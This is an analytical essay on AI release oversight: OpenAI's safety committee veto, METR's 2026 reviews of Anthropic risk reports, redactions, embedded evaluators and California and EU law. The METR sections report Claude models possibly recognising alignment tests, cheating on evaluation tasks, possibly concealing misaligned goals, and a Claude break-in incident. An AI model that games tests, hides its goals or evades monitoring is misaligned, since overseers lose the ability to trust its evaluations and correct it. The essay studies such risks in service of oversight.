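OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. The committee's power over releases became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed on restructuring terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those terms, the SSC can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can also attend meetings of the commercial company's board and receive the safety information that its directors get.

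The committee's power is stronger than the board's general power to reverse a decision under the Preparedness Framework, because the committee can act on a disagreement about the risk without finding that anyone broke OpenAI's rules. The chair's access to information matters almost as much, since the chair doesn't have to know which report to request.

The SSC does not appear to have used this power in public. Zico Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one. OpenAI has not publicly credited the committee with cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra either. The SSC may have influenced releases in private, or OpenAI's executives may have held models back before the committee had to.

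Who sits on the board also affects how likely anyone is to use the power to stop a launch. As of April 2026, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the commercial company's board, according to The New Yorker. Those directors would be stopping a product whose launch they also oversee. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Paul Christiano's later appointment to the Foundation's board partly addresses that concern.

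### Whether directors can use a veto

The board that fired Altman in 2023 used a much stronger power than a veto over one release, but its attempt to remove him failed within days. Mowshowitz, drawing on Hagey's reporting, blames this largely on how the directors communicated. Much of their evidence had come from Murati, and they kept quiet about their reasons partly to protect her. They didn't explain the firing even to her, though they had asked her to run the company. She then turned against them, and the employees backed Altman.

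Boards find it hard to act on information from private conversations because directors, even if they believe it, can't repeat it without exposing their source. If the DSB had routinely sent directors its decisions, they could have cited a document showing that only one enhancement had approval, without exposing anyone. The staff might still have sided with Altman, but the directors could have given them a reason not to.

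David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that a board oversees executives but doesn't manage the organisation. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He charged $1,500 an hour as a witness and was judging facts the lawyer had supplied. But the principle is sound, because a board that can't run its own tests has to rely on the company's review and so should care a great deal about whether it took place.

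A board can use its veto well against a danger that executives report or that becomes public before the launch, but it can do almost nothing about one they leave out, whether they are hiding it or sincerely think it minor. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having the SAG send its recommendation to the SSC and the chief executive at the same time, as the 2023 draft required for the whole board. The SSC should also meet the SAG's chair without other executives present.

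Advisers might soften their criticism further if they knew directors would read it, to avoid embarrassing the chief executive. That risk would be smaller if the board appointed the SAG's members, or at least had to approve their removal.

Another objection is that directors would drown in paper. Few have time to read a full Risk Report before every launch, and they don't need to. For Model X, management might write, "We have approved Model X for release on June 1 following our standard safety review." A more useful note would be only slightly longer:

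> The SAG recommended releasing Model X to vetted customers only. The chief executive has decided to make the model generally available on June 1, and the reasons are attached. Two of the SAG's seven members would delay all access, and their note is also attached. Outside specialists have not tested the model. The committee can still halt the release before June 1.

The SAG's chair should send this note, because the chief executive has the most reason to leave out its first sentence.

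## Checking the summary against the evidence

Directors who receive the safety advisers' recommendation at the same time as the chief executive still have to trust that it describes the tests correctly. An outsider can check this by tracing the summary's claims back to the test results. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published four reviews of this kind in 2026, all on risk assessments by Anthropic.

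### A survey that looked unanimous

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work. To show that the model couldn't yet do a researcher's job, Anthropic cited a survey in which "0 of 16" staff believed that, with better tools, it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card and found that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought this was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. As far as METR could tell at the time, all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

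The same survey was also the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finished in late April, Anthropic shared the survey questions and more detail on the follow-up. This time METR learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people eventually chose "no" and one gave no direct answer.

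The word "no" was also misleading. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title included the threshold that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%.

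Anthropic said the five changed their answers because they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it read only summaries of the conversations. But a leader who hears "0 of 16" will be more reassured than one who hears that almost a third of the staff surveyed initially disagreed.

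Anyone could have found the five original answers by comparing two public documents, but finding the missing answer and the 50% option required access to unpublished material.

### What METR found in the first two reviews

For the March review, Anthropic gave METR the full sabotage report, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review, but made little use of this power. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have told the public little about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

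METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its two main objections to Anthropic's argument were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence beyond the survey of the limits of the model's abilities. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment.

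Private answers sometimes resolved one doubt but raised another. For example, Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report within three weeks, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had mainly considered how reinforcement learning might produce harmful goals, when earlier stages of training might too.

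The May review was harsher. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Apart from the survey, its main complaint was that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. Anthropic again had a veto but redacted nothing.

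METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the section as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would, as METR expected, acknowledge the missing answer and describe the tool improvements in the survey question as "modest", as the form had. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the version that did not assume these corrections. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but leave the survey just as weak. Anthropic addressed that weakness more directly in its August report by adding CoBench, the test based on real research problems.

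### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR grades the reasoning behind a claim separately from whether it agrees with the claim. In the May review, it agreed with four of the five claims it graded but found significant problems in the reasoning for three. A chief executive who hears only that METR agrees with the company would reasonably assume that METR also found the reasoning sound.

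METR's agreement depended on evidence outside the Risk Report. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had run its own tests. METR said it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it relied only on what Anthropic presented. Its confidence in March was also based partly on the model having been public for weeks without a major incident.

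When a chief executive decides whether to release a new model, nobody outside the company has used it yet, so an argument that depends on months of uneventful public use can't justify the release.

A weak argument can also lead to the right conclusion once and the wrong one later. Suppose a company runs Anthropic's survey on two models. The first has almost no chance of replacing a researcher within three months, and the second has a 40% chance. Honest, well-informed staff would choose "Unlikely" both times, so the summary would be the same. If outside reviewers had agreed with the first conclusion, the chief executive might trust the survey more when reading about the second model, even though the survey no longer works for that model.

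Leaders can protect themselves by asking every reviewer whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the company's evidence alone. In May, METR answered that it probably would not have, and any summary should include that answer next to the verdict.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR's October review of the misalignment section used less evidence than the earlier two reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change while Anthropic checked the text.

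They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities is much less reassuring to a leader than one based on safeguards or alignment training, because the company is trying to make its models more capable.

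Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these examples led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, METR had found that the missing passages made little difference, but in August the omissions made the safeguards look better than they were, whatever Anthropic's reason for them.

METR had far more evidence for its November review, which covered the section on automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that evidence, which includes data on training and computing power, unreleased models' test scores, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic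 had set at a doubling of the pace of progress.

The public and private versions of the report differed on this point. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

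The public sentence fairly reported Anthropic's best guess but left out the statement that the figure could plausibly exceed two. Readers most needed that statement because no one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could have included it without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review | Verdict on the risk | Main reservation |
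|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Full report, internal criticism, answers to questions | Veto and redaction; one minor point reworded | Agreed it was very low | The model may recognise tests, and the limits of its abilities are unclear |
| May, automated research (February report) | Unpublished supplement, survey questions | Veto and redaction; nothing removed | Agreed it was very low | Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |
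| October, misalignment (August report) | Internal report only | Veto and redaction; nothing removed | Best guess was low | Mostly because the models' capabilities are limited |
| November, automated research (August report) | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Agreed it was low | The models may have crossed the warning threshold |

### What Anthropic removed in November

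On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, the study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

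METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

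That table shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't judge METR's interpretation of the missing evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them so that the study could happen, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

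### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who receives only a finished report can find errors in it but will struggle to find what its writers left out. Employee-like access should help. In October, Anthropic gave it to six METR staff, who work in its offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Removing the veto matters because METR wrote three earlier reviews knowing that Anthropic could block them, though it never did.

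OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later, with four embedded assessors, including METR. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic gives one organisation broad access, while OpenAI divides narrower access among four. If several assessors' work overlaps, they can check one another, and a company would find it harder to rely only on the one it prefers. But if one studies the monitoring and another the model's reasoning, perhaps neither can judge whether OpenAI's whole argument for a release is sound. Delays could matter more than redactions for a release decision, because even a complete report is of little use to directors who receive it after the launch.

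Embedded access is also quite different from an ordinary pre-release test. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card, although METR approved the final text.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewer has read anything. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search for security incidents had missed. They recorded the fourth break-in by a Claude model.

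### Secrecy and independence

Anthropic argues for keeping some evidence private because it could help malicious people, and other evidence, such as information about training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic presents embedded evaluators as the solution. These evaluators see the private information, then publish their reasoned conclusions and the evidence they can share.

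Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks conclusions alone are not enough, and that the field first needs much more concrete evidence in public. Publishing it would let companies copy safety methods that work elsewhere and let independent scientists, who gain much less from fast AI development, join the debate over standards. It would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because other researchers could see how they reached their verdicts.

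Published evidence can help competitors build more powerful models as well as safer ones, so Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions is somewhat persuasive even for readers who care only about safety. The explanation is also very convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company's lead.

Publishing different kinds of evidence carries different risks. A recipe for faster training could help a competitor much more than knowing how often a monitor misses bad behaviour, or how many staff first answered "yes" in a survey. Details of how to evade a monitor could be dangerous, but a company could usually publish the monitor's failure rate without them. Companies should have to justify each redaction separately, and a second evaluator could check whether each justification is true.

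In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all, arguing that it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

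Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, but the point about authority still stands. METR can't halt a release, and it needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

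The objection about independence is harder to settle. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic's arguments in each of the three reviews that Anthropic could have vetoed, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, but a reviewer with friends at the company might also give it the benefit of the doubt on a close judgement, perhaps without noticing.

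Cotra's proposal would be the best answer to Gyges, because readers who can see the evidence needn't worry much about who an evaluator's friends are. The November study fell short of that proposal, since readers had to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence. Cotra concedes that perfect openness is impossible, and that METR described the methods of its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident but left out the prompts and code.

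Using other reviewers would help too. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm, though they get less access and narrower publication rights than METR does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet used its power to request an outside review when The Next Web covered the August report.

### Checks by employees

Employees can compare a summary with what they saw themselves. Anthropic promises to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. If the five people who changed their survey answers were among those readers, they could have noticed that "0 of 16" left something out.

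Anthropic narrowed this readership in July 2026. A smaller group is less likely to leak the report, but also less likely to include someone who knows about a particular omission. Suppose five of a company's 4,000 employees know about a serious fault that the report doesn't mention. If the company chooses 200 readers at random, the chance that at least one of the five is among them is only about 23%. A company can do much better by choosing readers who ran the tests or operate the safeguards, and by including people who didn't help write the report.

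OpenAI employees could use their right to request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations in the same way. Whoever ran the 20 attempts on the hypothetical Model X could check whether the advisers mentioned how few there were. But the summary might omit the number even if the full recommendation included it. An employee also has to know that there is something to ask about. OpenAI could fix both problems by automatically sending each test team the passages of the full recommendation that describe its work.

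Neither check achieves much if an employee who finds a misleading statement is afraid to report it, or if the report goes to the person who made the statement.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the public may never get to use.

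The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a rating of "low" that some staff disputed, but it would be much less likely to protect a claim to have run a test that the company had skipped. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had misled people could cost it more.

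A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published version long after the release.

The European Union asks for something closer to the release recommendation. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable,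 including its safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The public sees much less than regulators do, because the code requires companies to publish only summarised versions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators can also ask for further documents and test a model themselves. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is therefore better placed than almost any other outsider to check a company's reasoning, if it has enough experts to read the reports closely.

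Both systems also protect people who report problems. In California, a company may not punish or silence employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share their reports with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly sharing partly fills a gap in OpenAI's framework, which doesn't commit the company to telling the board about reported breaches.

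The California protection covers people responsible for managing these risks, which may not include an engineer on a product team who notices that a monitor isn't running. A safety tester who thinks a summary is too optimistic would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is substantial or that the company broke the law, and a vague phrase such as "residual risk low" may not meet either test. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and it extends to contractors and former staff as well as employees. It applies to breaches of the law, so a tester whose caveat was dropped from a summary would still have to work out whether omitting it was illegal.
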